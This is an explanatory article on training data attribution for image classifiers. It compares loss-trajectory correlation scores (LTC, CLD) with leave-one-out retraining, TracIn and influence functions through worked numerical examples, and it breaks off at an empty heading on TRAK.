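# Attributing model performance to training examples from their loss trajectories

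## What it means for a training example to help or hurt a model

Training data attribution scores each example in a model's training set for its effect on what the trained model does. People use these scores to find mislabelled data, explain particular errors and decide which data to train on next. Most methods compute the scores from gradients or by retraining the model on altered data, and both can take a lot of computation. *Coresets from Trajectories* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and Roy, 2025) proposed a method that needs less. It logs the model's loss on every example during training, and scores each training example by how closely the changes in its loss follow those on data kept out of training. Whether such a score measures an example's effect depends on what "effect" means.

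### How one image changes a classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of photographs, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as frog, ship and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small 14-layer classifier on it to 90.0% accuracy.

The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a list of numbers written θ. For each image, it outputs a probability for every class. The loss ℓ(θ, z) on a labelled image z measures how badly that output fits the label. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to "frog" for a photograph of a frog, the loss is about 0.11. If it assigns 0.1, the same as guessing uniformly among ten classes, the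 loss is about 2.30.

The gradient of that loss, ∇ℓ(θ, z), lists for every parameter how fast the loss would rise if the parameter increased slightly. A short move against the gradient therefore lowers the loss on that image. Stochastic gradient descent makes such moves for a small random batch of images at a time. With B images in the batch and a learning rate η that sets the size of the step, one update is

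θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (η/B) · Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), where the sum runs over the images z in the batch.

Summers and Dinneen used batches of 512 examples, so one pass through the training set, called an epoch, took about 98 updates. They trained the network for 500 epochs. A checkpoint is a copy of the network's parameters at one point in training, such as the end of an epoch.

The model uses the same parameters for every image, so an update that lowers the loss on one photograph of a frog also raises or lowers the loss on every other image. This is how a training example can affect performance on images outside the training set. Researchers measure that performance as the average loss on a set of examples kept out of training, called the held-out, validation or query set. A training example's effect depends on which held-out set is used. For example, a blurred photograph of a frog might help on blurred photographs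 and do nothing, or some harm, on sharp ones.

### Influence as a counterfactual

Write L for the held-out loss. The influence of a training image z is the difference that its presence makes:

influence(z) = L(model trained without z) − L(model trained with z)

A positive value means that the held-out loss would have been higher without the image, so the image helped. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), calls helpful examples proponents and harmful ones opponents. *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, by Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), subtracts in the opposite order, so a helpful example has a negative value when loss is the quantity of interest.

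Usually only one of the two models in the definition has been trained, so it is easy to misread the record of a real run. The loss on one frog image may fall along with the held-out loss throughout training even though the image's influence is close to zero, because the thousands of other frog images in the training set would have lowered the held-out loss just as far without it.

An example's influence also depends on the rest of the training data. *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* (Covert, Ji and colleagues, 2024) trained small models, such as logistic regression, on many random datasets with and without a given example. The example's average contribution shrank as a power of the dataset's size, often with an exponent between 1 and 1.5, so ten times more data cuts it by a factor of roughly 10 to 30. Some examples made the model worse on average.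 A single example commonly helped in one random dataset and hurt in another of the same size.

### Leave-one-out retraining

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to train on everything, then remove that example and train again. Statisticians have long used this procedure, called leave-one-out retraining, on regression models. Measuring the influence of all n examples this way takes n + 1 training runs, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out, and for a large modern model even one extra run may be infeasible.

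For CIFAR-10, this requires 50,001 training runs. The method in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) reaches that speed on an NVIDIA A100, so all the runs would take about 46 hours. Noise is a bigger problem than the computing time.

Training starts from random parameters and visits the images in random order, so two runs on identical data give different models. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of their network, varying only the sources of randomness, and the test loss had a standard deviation of 0.0072. The effect of one image is much smaller. Blind guessing gives a loss of 2.30 and the trained network's test loss was about 0.35, so the 50,000 images together reduced the loss by 1.95, or about 0.00004 each. This is a generous estimate for the average image, since each addition to a large dataset tends to help less than the one before. The noise in a single run is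 some 180 times larger. Averaging over runs reduces the noise only with the square root of their number, so it would take roughly 70,000 runs with the image and 70,000 without it just to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect. Even at 3.29 seconds a run, the runs without the image would take more than two and a half days of computing, and every other image would need its own set.

Fixing the random seed isn't enough to isolate the frog's effect on the model. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight of the starting network by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows, and nothing else. After three epochs, the changed and unchanged networks differed by ten percentage points in accuracy. At the end of training, their test losses were 0.3519 and 0.3434, a gap about as large as the usual spread between runs. Repeating the experiment with other weights produced roughly as much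 variation as using new seeds. Removing an image from its batch presumably changes the weights by much more than one bit.

When a model is retrained only once, the result on a single test image is no more reliable than an average over the test set for judging a training example's effect. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, ran the same CIFAR-10 training 60,000 times. One test image was classified correctly in 36.2% of the runs, so two runs on identical data disagree 46% of the time about whether they get it right. If someone removed a frog image from the training set, retrained once and saw the result for that test image change, they would have learned almost nothing about the frog image's effect.

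Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested how often the effect of one example can be distinguished from noise. They cut CIFAR-10 down to 500 training and 500 test images, left out each training image in turn, retrained a small network from ten different starting points and ran a significance test for every pair of training and test images. The average p-value was 0.69, so the typical effect was indistinguishable from zero. The average was only 0.025 on 150 handwritten digits, when the starting parameters were fixed and only the order of the batches varied. Effects are more reliable still in simple models. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) found that, for logistic regression on handwritten digits, a mathematical estimate of the effect of leaving out an example closely matched the result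 of actual retraining.

The counterfactual makes sense, but it is hard to observe. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy", because removing an example only slightly shifts the distribution of models that training might produce, and detecting the shift takes many samples. The usual fix is to define influence as an average over random training runs, which *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) calls expected leave-one-out. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated that estimating this average for 50,000 examples would take millions of runs, even at a coarse precision of 0.1 in the probability of a correct answer. They instead trained 4,000 networks, each on a random 70% of CIFAR-100 (a sister dataset with a hundred classes), and for each example compared the networks that had trained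 on it with those that had not, so every network contributed to every comparison. However, the result describes influence within a somewhat smaller dataset.

An example's average effect over many runs describes the training procedure, but someone studying one particular model may care about the run that produced it. The answer can differ between runs. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same example can look critical in one run and irrelevant in the next. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower counterfactual suited to a single run, which leaves the example out of one update, replays the remaining updates with the same batches, and compares the final losses. Under this definition, an example can have different effects at different points of training, as *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026)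 notes. A log of losses comes from one run, and it is not obvious which of these quantities we should expect it to predict.

### Hard, similar or helpful

The influence of a training image of a frog depends on whether training on it lowered the held-out loss. Scores that measure how hard the image is to learn, or how closely it resembles the held-out images, can easily be mistaken for measures of influence.

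An example's difficulty can be measured from the training record alone, without held-out data. The "forgetting" score counts how often the network misclassifies an image that it had previously got right, and another score, EL2N, measures the size of the network's error early in training. A truck labelled "frog" is hard to learn, but so is a correctly labelled frog of a rare kind, which may be the only image that prepares the network for similar frogs in the held-out set. Feldman and Zhang found both sorts among the examples that networks memorise, which are those a network tends to get right only if it has trained on them. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, about 32% of the training images had high memorisation scores. Removing them lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equally large random selection. As a group, the memorised images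 therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even with mislabelled ones included.

Nagaraj and colleagues report that the images whose loss trajectories differ most from the held-out pattern are usually atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. A mislabelled truck and a rare frog both fit that description, but one would want to delete only the truck.

Resemblance is a better guide to influence, but an imperfect one. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs in which a single training image substantially raised the chance of a correct answer on a single test image, and in most of the pairs they found, the two images looked alike. But a training example can resemble a test example without having much influence on it. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) considers the extreme case of a training example that is an exact copy of the test example. Removing the copy hardly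 changes the loss if there are plenty of similar examples of the same class around it. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, likewise warn that visual similarity is an incomplete guide to how much training on one image affects the model's output on another.

### Where the evidence can come from

Attribution methods can use three sources of evidence. The first is retraining the model on changed data and observing the result. The second is gradients, which the best-known methods of this kind, TracIn and influence functions, use to calculate what retraining would show without doing it. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey sorts the main methods into these two classes. The third source is logged losses, which consist of one number per example per checkpoint and require no extra gradients or retraining. The loss-trajectory score uses only these losses, and is the correlation between the loss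 changes of a training example and those of held-out data. Because the log records only what happened in the run that took place, inferring influence from it requires a further argument.

In most of the literature, "trajectory-based attribution" refers to the path that the parameters take from update to update. Deng and colleagues use the term for TracIn, SGD-influence, SOURCE and DVEmb. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) class the first three as gradient methods that trace a path in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. None of the four methods is based on loss trajectories. Each point on the parameter path is a complete set of the network's weights, whereas each point on a training example's loss trajectory is a single number, so logging the loss at the end of each of 500 epochs gives a list of 500 numbers.

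## How the loss-trajectory score is computed and what its sign means

The loss-trajectory score has two published versions. *Finding the Muses* (Nagaraj, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2025), a March preprint, introduced Loss Trajectory Correlation (LTC). In August, three of its four authors introduced Correlation of Loss Differences (CLD) in *Coresets from Trajectories*, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published later that year. Both versions start from the same comparison between loss changes, and both papers use the score to choose a coreset, a subset of the training data that trains a model nearly as well as the full set.

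### Comparing two images

Suppose a network trains for T epochs, with a checkpoint after each. Write θₜ for the parameters after epoch t, and θ₀ for the parameters before training. Over epoch t, the loss on an image z changes by

Δₜ(z) = ℓ(θₜ, z) − ℓ(θₜ₋₁, z),

which is negative when the loss falls. The T changes, in order, make up the image's loss-difference trajectory, Δ(z). For a training image z and a held-out image q, LTC is the correlation between their two trajectories:

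LTC(z, q) = ρ(Δ(z), Δ(q)).

Nagaraj and colleagues chose Pearson's correlation for ρ because it ignores scale and is easy to compute. For two lists x and y of the same length, with averages x̄ and ȳ, it is

ρ(x, y) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √[Σ (xₜ − x̄)² · Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²].

The result lies between −1 and +1. It is +1 if one list equals a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and −1 if the multiple is negative. Adding a constant to every value in either list does not change the result.

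The formula is symmetric, so swapping z and q leaves the score unchanged. The score also doesn't require the network to have trained on z, so it can be computed for two held-out images. Influence is not symmetric, because it is the change in the loss on q when z is removed from the training set.

### From pairs to one score per training image

To rank training images, one needs a single number for each. In the LTC paper, Nagaraj and colleagues computed the correlation with every held-out image separately and took the average of the results. With Q held-out images,

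average LTC(z) = (1/Q) · Σ ρ(Δ(z), Δ(q)), where the sum runs over all held-out images q.

CLD reverses the order. It first averages the loss changes of the held-out images that share z's label, and then computes one correlation. If z belongs to class c, and V_c is the set of held-out images of that class,

CLD(z) = ρ(Δ(z), Δ̄_c), where Δ̄_c = (1/|V_c|) · Σ Δ(q) and the sum runs over the images q in V_c.

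For CIFAR-100, LTC requires 500 million correlations (50,000 training images times 10,000 held-out ones), while CLD requires one per training image. The order of averaging also affects the scores. Pearson's correlation rescales every trajectory to the same size, so each held-out image counts equally in the LTC average, whereas held-out images whose losses vary widely count for more in CLD.

Average LTC and CLD can differ widely. For example, suppose there are only two held-out images, both of z's class. Over four epochs, the loss on the first changes by (−0.5, −0.3, −0.2, 0) and the loss on the second by (0, −0.02, −0.03, −0.05), which is the same pattern reversed and ten times smaller. A training image whose loss changes match those of the first has a correlation of +1 with the first and −1 with the second, so its average LTC is 0. Its CLD is +1, because the first image's larger changes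 outweigh the second's in the average trajectory.

Average LTC also has a lower maximum than CLD, which can always reach 1 in principle. No training image can correlate perfectly with many held-out images that differ from one another, and its average correlation can be at most the square root of the mean correlation between held-out images (counting each image's correlation with itself). If that mean is 0.25, the maximum is 0.5, so a score of 0.4 would be near the top of the range for average LTC but unremarkable for CLD.

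CLD also compares each training example only with held-out examples of the same class. Under LTC, a frog image's score included its correlations with held-out trucks and ships, although the final selection took equal numbers from each class. The experiments in the CLD paper use class averages, but its convergence proof uses the average over the entire held-out set, so the proof covers a slightly different score from the one tested.

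To compare CLD with other attribution methods, Nagaraj and colleagues also define a variant for one training image and one query image that is identical to LTC(z, q).

The two papers also differ in where the held-out images come from. The LTC paper uses the entire test set to select coresets and then measures their accuracy on the same images, so information about the test set influences the selection. The CLD paper sets aside part of the training data instead.

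### The procedure on CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, 500 in each of its hundred classes. The CLD procedure on it runs as follows.

1. Set aside 10% of the images, 50 from each class, as the held-out set. This leaves 450 per class to train on.
2. Train a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, for 164 epochs. After each epoch, record its loss on every training and held-out image.
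3. Subtract each recorded loss from the next one, to get the changes.
4. For each class, average the changes of its 50 held-out images epoch by epoch.
5. Correlate each training image's changes with the average for its class.
6. Rank the images within each class by the result, and keep as many from the top as the coreset needs.

The network that produces the scores can be smaller than the one that will train on the coreset, and is then called a proxy model. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, Nagaraj and colleagues set aside only 1% of the training images. Each class average is therefore computed from about 13 images, so two or three unusual ones can noticeably change its shape.

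Computing the first change in loss requires the loss of the untrained network, which the published pseudocode does not record. Anyone implementing the method has to add that measurement or start from the second epoch. This choice can affect the scores because losses often change most at the start of training.

The losses recorded during ordinary training don't quite match the definition, because the network processes each image at a different point in the epoch and in a randomly cropped, sometimes mirrored form. By default, the code that Nagaraj and colleagues released therefore measures the training losses in a separate pass after each epoch, using the same parameters for every image.

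The log can also be shorter or coarser. On the web page *CLD*, the paper's first author suggests recording losses every two or three epochs, or using only the first 30 to 45 epochs out of 90. Either option changes what the score can detect. If the log stops at epoch 30, the loss of an image that the network learns at epoch 60 will look flat, and the image's score will depend on whatever small changes its loss made before epoch 30.

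Nagaraj and colleagues report that ImageNet scores from runs with five different random seeds differed by less than 0.00001 on average, which is surprisingly little. If the epoch-to-epoch noise were independent between runs, a weak correlation estimated from 90 changes would have a standard error of about 0.1 in each run, roughly ten thousand times larger. Perhaps most of the movement in the losses comes from the training schedule, which is the same in every run, but that alone seems unlikely to produce such close agreement. It would be sensible to repeat the check before relying on small differences between scores.

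### How the authors read the sign

In the LTC paper, Nagaraj and colleagues describe a positive score as "aligned learning dynamics", meaning that in epochs when the loss on the training image falls, the loss on the held-out image tends to fall too. They say this suggests that the two images share features and that learning from the first improves the model's performance on the second.

They describe a negative score as "conflicting learning dynamics", in which reducing the loss on the training image increases the loss on the held-out one. They suggest this may happen when two images contain dissimilar or contradictory features, so improving on one makes the network worse on the other.

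Each reading describes two loss curves and makes a claim about cause. A correlation is not enough to support the causal claim. The description can also be wrong, because the score can be strongly negative without either loss rising.

To illustrate their interpretation, the authors picked random test images from ImageNet and, for each one, displayed the training images of the same class with the highest positive and the most negative LTC, computed with a ResNet-18. People who look at a conflicting pair will naturally find a reason for the conflict, such as an unusual pose or a cluttered background.

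If the test image shows a tiger, the most "conflicting" training image labelled "tiger" might be a mislabelled striped house cat (ImageNet has a separate "tiger cat" class), a tiger half hidden behind the bars of a cage, or an ordinary tiger that the network learned late. We may be able to spot a wrong label by looking at the training image, but we can't see from it whether training on that image raised the loss on the test image.

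The extreme scores are also less informative than they look, because each class has so many training images. ImageNet has about 1,280 per class. Even if their loss changes were noise, unrelated to those of the test image, the most negative of the 1,280 correlations over 90 epochs would be around −0.3.

### A worked example

Suppose the average loss on the held-out frogs starts at 2.3, the value for guessing among ten classes, and changes by −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and 0 over four epochs. The table compares this trajectory with those of four training images. The last column gives the cosine, which is Pearson's correlation computed without subtracting the averages.

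| Image | Losses | Changes | Score | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out average | 2.3, 1.8, 1.5, 1.3, 1.3 | −0.5, −0.3, −0.2, 0 | | |
| A | 2.3, 1.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | −1.0, −0.6, −0.4, 0 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 2.3, 2.55, 2.7, 2.8, 2.8 | +0.25, +0.15, +0.10, 0 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 2.3, 2.2, 2.0, 1.7, 1.3 | −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 | −0.99 | +0.50 |
| D | 2.3, 2.4, 2.7, 3.1, 3.7 | +0.1, +0.3, +0.4, +0.6 | +1 | −0.45 |

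Images A and B fit the authors' descriptions because, whenever the held-out loss falls, the loss on A falls by twice as much and the loss on B rises.

C's score is almost as negative as possible, even though its loss falls in every epoch and the held-out loss never rises. Both losses start at 2.3 and end at 1.3.

The held-out changes and C's changes both average −0.25. Subtracting that average gives (−0.25, −0.05, +0.05, +0.25) for the held-out loss and (+0.15, +0.05, −0.05, −0.15) for C. In the first epoch, the held-out loss fell by more than its average and C's loss fell by less than its own. The reverse happened in the last epoch. The products of the paired values add up to −0.08, the squares add up to 0.13 for the held-out loss and 0.05 for C, and −0.08/√(0.13 × 0.05) is about −0.99.

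C's score is negative only because the network learned C late. A negative score can mean that the network learned an image later than the typical held-out image, or that the two actually conflict. "Conflicting example" is a reasonable name for an image with a negative score, but more evidence is needed to show that there is a real conflict.

D shows the same problem on the positive side. Its changes are the held-out changes plus 0.6, so its loss rises in every epoch and ends far above the level of guessing. It still scores +1, the same as A, because its loss rises most slowly when the held-out loss falls fastest. I would not expect many real images to behave like D.

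### What the correlation discards

Pearson's correlation discards the size of the changes. If all of A's changes were a thousand times smaller, its score would still be +1. This makes it easier to compare images whose losses have different ranges, but it also means an image that barely affects training can outrank one that changes the model a lot.

It also discards the average trend, which is why C and D come out wrong. Most losses fall during training, so almost any two images look related unless the trend is removed. Correlating the raw losses instead of their differences gives C a score of +0.83 against the held-out average. Taking differences removes the starting level, and subtracting the averages then removes the steady decline. The score then compares when each loss fell faster or slower than its own average rate.

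The cosine in the last column of the table keeps the trend, so it is positive for C and negative for D, matching the direction in which their losses moved. But nearly every image the network learns would also get a positive cosine, including many with nothing particular in common with the held-out set. Neither formula distinguishes a shared decline in loss from a specific relationship between two images.

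Large changes affect the score far more than small ones because the formula multiplies deviations together. Suppose a training image has loss changes of (−2, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1) and the held-out average has changes of (−1.5, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1). The two losses move in opposite directions in four of the five epochs, but the score is +0.97 because both fall sharply in the first. The CIFAR-100 procedure cuts the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 81 and 121, and losses on most images usually fall sharply after such a cut. A handful of the 164 changes may therefore determine much of the score.

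### Mislabelled, rare and easy images

As the network learns to recognise trucks, its loss on a truck labelled "frog" rises, while its loss on held-out frogs falls. Much later, the network may memorise the wrong label, and its loss on the truck drops. If the truck's loss changes are (+0.8, +0.4, −1.0, −2.0), it scores −0.96 against the held-out average in the table, with both the early rise and the late fall lowering the score.

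A rare frog with the correct label may look much like C. The network learns the common frogs first and this one late, so it scores about −0.99, slightly lower than the mislabelled truck. Deleting images from the bottom of the ranking would therefore remove the rare frog first, even though it is neither noisy nor redundant, the two kinds of image that CLD gives less weight to according to Nagaraj and colleagues.

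The pairwise form does not separate the rare training frog from the mislabelled truck either. Suppose the held-out set contains a frog of the same rare kind, with loss changes of (−0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5). The rare training frog has a pairwise score of +0.94 with it, but the mislabelled truck scores +0.99, because its loss also fell late. The score is high for images that the network learned at the same time, whether or not training on one improves the network's prediction on the other.

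Easy images usually get high scores. If the loss on an image of a plain green frog drops from 2.3 to 0.1 in the first epoch and stays there, the image's score is +0.80, regardless of how many similar images the training set contains.

The score is harder to predict for an image that the network had already learned when logging began. The image's loss is close to zero and barely changes, but the correlation ignores the size of the changes, so even tiny ones can produce a large score. Changes of (−0.002, −0.001, 0, +0.001) score +0.99, and the same changes in reverse order score −0.99. If the loss does not change at all, the score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Such images are a particular concern when the starting model has already trained on similar data.

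The log contains some information that the score omits. Before calling an image conflicting, one can check whether its loss ever rose while the held-out loss was falling. B would pass this check, as would the mislabelled truck, whose loss rose over the first two epochs even though it fell overall, but C would fail. Passing would not show that training on the image did harm, but the check would rule out images that were merely learned late.

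The distinction between a late-learned image and a harmful one matters less for choosing a coreset, because the procedure keeps only the top-ranked images. It matters much more for cleaning a dataset or explaining an error, where the two kinds of image call for opposite decisions.

### Earlier scores from training histories

Researchers used training histories to judge examples well before LTC. Most of these methods, including the forgetting score and the three described here, use no held-out data. Area under the margin takes the gap between the network's raw output for the labelled class and its highest output for any other class, and averages it over training, so a mislabelled example tends to get a low value. Dataset cartography maps each example by the mean and variability, over training, of the probability that the model gives to its label. *SmallToLarge (S2L)*, by Yang, Mishra and colleagues,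 uses the whole loss trajectory. It trains a small language model, groups examples whose losses follow similar paths, and samples from the groups to choose fine-tuning data for a larger model.

The loss-trajectory score could be a form of attribution because the same training image can score differently against different held-out images. How much the held-out set adds in practice depends on the shape of its loss curves. If the average held-out loss falls early and then flattens for every class, the correlation with it will mostly measure how early the network learned each training image, which is close to what the older scores measure. One could test this by scoring the same training images against two quite different held-out sets, such as sharp and blurred photographs of the same classes. If the two rankings were nearly identical, the score would be measuring the difficulty of the training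 images.

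## How TracIn and influence functions assign credit

TracIn also starts from changes in loss, but it considers them one update at a time, so each change can be traced to the training example behind that update. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method and approximated these changes with gradients. Influence functions use gradients too, but they start from the finished model and estimate how it would change if one example were given slightly less weight in training.

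### Crediting one update at a time

Suppose every update uses a single training image. If step t uses image z, the loss on a test image q changes from ℓ(θₜ, q) to ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q), and z gets the credit or the blame. Idealised TracIn adds up these changes:

TracInIdeal(z, q) = Σ [ℓ(θₜ, q) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q)], where the sum runs over the steps t that used z.

A fall in test loss counts as positive, so proponents have positive totals and opponents have negative ones.

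Each step uses exactly one image, so the credits of all the training images add up to the total fall in test loss. Leave-one-out influences do not generally add up this way. If the training set contains two copies of the same frog, leave-one-out may give both a score of zero, whereas TracIn credits each for its own updates. Pruthi and colleagues see this as an advantage of TracIn. It helps explain how the test loss fell, but not whether the second copy is worth keeping.

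The idealised score is impractical because it requires choosing the test images before training and measuring their losses before and after every update. Real updates also use batches, and there is no obvious way to divide one loss change among 512 images. Logging losses once per epoch makes this much harder, since each recorded change combines the effects of the entire training set.

### From loss changes to gradients

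Gradients make the division possible. For a small step, the change in test loss is approximately the dot product of the test gradient and the step (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results):

ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q) − ℓ(θₜ, q) ≈ ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ).

An update on z alone moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), where ηₜ is the learning rate. Substituting this gives

ℓ(θₜ, q) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z).

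So the test loss falls when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The size of the fall also depends on the gradients' lengths, which the loss-trajectory score discards.

For a batch of B images, the approximate loss change is a sum of B terms, one for each image. An image's term is ηₜ/B times the dot product of its gradient with the test gradient.

This still requires the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only the saved checkpoints:

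TracInCP(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, q), where the sum runs over the checkpoints i.

The formula assumes that training visits each image once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. It does not depend on whether the model trained on z, so one can also compute it for a new image. The result then estimates the effect the image would have had if training had visited it at those checkpoints.

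Pruthi and colleagues tested the gradient approximation on a small network for handwritten digits. The predicted and actual loss changes had a correlation of 0.978 over individual updates and 100 test images. The scores also depend on the choice of checkpoints. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with deliberately wrong labels, scores from epoch 30 identified more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from epoch 150 identified more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned the classes at different times.

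The main evaluation in the TracIn paper used self-influence, the score of a training image with itself. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed, the top fifth of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. However, the dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so self-influence is closer to a measure of difficulty. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that the scores between different images are right.

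### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model separates frogs from toads using two features, green and spots, each equal to 1 if the animal has it and 0 if not. The model's output is θ₁ · green + θ₂ · spots. The target is +1 for a frog and −1 for a toad, and the loss is half the squared difference between output and target. Of the 20 training images, 16 show green animals without spots (eight frogs and eight toads), and four show spotted animals that are not green (three frogs and one toad). The test image shows a green frog with spots.

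Both parameters start at zero, where the test loss is 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.1. An update on one spotted frog raises θ₂ to 0.1 and lowers the test loss to 0.405. The frog's exact credit is +0.095, and the gradient formula gives +0.1. The next update, on a green toad, lowers θ₁ to −0.1 and returns the test loss to 0.5. The toad's exact credit is −0.095, and the gradient formula gives −0.09. The exact credits sum to zero because the test loss ended where it began.

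If we start again from zero and use all 20 images in every update, the green frogs and green toads cancel out, so θ₁ stays at zero, while θ₂ rises towards 0.5, the average target of the four spotted animals. Suppose we save checkpoints when θ₂ is 0.1, 0.3 and, at the end, 0.5.

At the last checkpoint, the model's output for the test frog is 0.5, so the test gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). The gradient for a green frog is (−1, 0), and its dot product with the test gradient is 0.5. The gradient for a spotted frog is (0, −0.5), and the dot product is 0.25. The table gives the dot products at each checkpoint, and the TracIn score is 0.1 times their sum.

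| Training image | θ₂ = 0.1 | θ₂ = 0.3 | θ₂ = 0.5 | TracIn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green frog | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.210 |
| Spotted frog | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 | +0.155 |
| Green toad | −0.90 | −0.70 | −0.50 | −0.210 |
| Spotted toad | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.75 | −0.265 |

The green frog is the strongest proponent. Adding more checkpoints would not change this, because the model's error on the green frog is at least as large as its error on the spotted one throughout training.

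The scores also depend on how long training continues. Once θ₂ reaches 0.5, the 20 gradients cancel and the model stops changing, but every further checkpoint adds 0.05 to the green frog's score and subtracts 0.05 from the green toad's. This matters less for a large network that eventually fits nearly every training image, because its gradients become tiny.

### Reweighting one example at the optimum

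*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* adapted a technique from robust statistics to modern machine learning. Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training images, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Giving one image z a small extra weight ε changes the quantity to be minimised to R(θ) + εℓ(θ, z). At the new minimum, θ̂ + Δ, the gradient must be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇ℓ(θ̂ + Δ, z) = 0.

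The gradient of R is zero at θ̂, and moving a short distance Δ changes it by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. If ε and Δ are both small, one can ignore terms that contain their product, which leaves

HΔ + ε∇ℓ(θ̂, z) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(θ̂, z).

Each image has a weight of 1/n in R, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Taking the dot product of the resulting Δ with the gradient of the held-out loss L gives the estimate:

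influence(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂, z).

As before, a positive value means that z helped. The formula uses the same kinds of gradient as TracIn, but takes both from the final model and puts the inverse Hessian between them. For large networks, approximate solvers compute H⁻¹∇L once for a given held-out loss, without inverting the matrix. The dot product of this vector with each training gradient gives the scores.

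### What the inverse Hessian does

The Hessian describes how strongly the training data constrain each parameter. In the frog example, 16 of the 20 images constrain θ₁ and four constrain θ₂, so the curvatures are 0.8 and 0.2. The inverse Hessian multiplies the green part of a gradient by 1/0.8 = 1.25 and the spotted part by 1/0.2 = 5.

Removing one green frog leaves 15 green animals to determine θ₁, but removing a spotted frog leaves only three animals to determine θ₂, so θ₂ moves much further for the same gradient. This example is small enough that we can retrain the model exactly. The last two columns give the change in test loss from removing each image.

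| Training image | TracIn score | Influence-function estimate | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green frog | +0.210 | +0.031 | +0.036 |
| Spotted frog | +0.155 | +0.063 | +0.097 |
| Green toad | −0.210 | −0.031 | −0.031 |
| Spotted toad | −0.265 | −0.188 | −0.125 |

The influence function ranks the spotted frog above the green frog, as does retraining, while TracIn ranks them in the opposite order. The influence estimates are less accurate for the spotted animals because removing one of only four is not a small change. For the spotted toad, the estimated fall in test loss is larger than the test loss itself, which is 0.125.

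A similar effect appears with real images. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* used logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful for a test 7 and every 1 appeared harmful, because pixel values are never negative. With the full formula, many of the harmful training images were 7s.

### When the assumptions fail

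The derivation of influence functions requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction and the model to be at the minimum. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition.

If the curvature for θ₂ were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the inverse Hessian would multiply the spotted part of a gradient by 1,000. If it were −0.2, the multiplier would be −5 and the spotted frog would look harmful. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every curvature. But damping can change the ranking. In the original example, the green frog moves back into first place once λ exceeds 0.4, and at λ = 1 the multipliers are 0.56 and 0.83. As λ increases, the multipliers become nearly equal and the ranking approaches that of the plain dot product, which is TracIn with only the final checkpoint.

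The first step of the derivation assumes that the gradient of R is zero, which is not true if training stops early. In that case, retraining without an image may change the model mostly because training went on for longer.

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) splits the gap between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Three concern what the formula describes: it starts from the trained parameters instead of a fresh initialisation, damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, and the trained model has not converged. The other two are errors from the linear approximation and from the numerical solver. In the paper's experiments, the first three parts accounted for most of the gap.

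Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This describes how the trained model would change if one raised its loss on a training example z while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their current values. They argue that this approximation is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples. It is less clearly suited to deciding which images to leave out of a new training run.

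Influence functions also ignore when the model trained on each example. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* describes a network trained on one dataset and then another. The formula treats the final parameters as optimal for both, even though the network may have forgotten much of the first.

### TRAK

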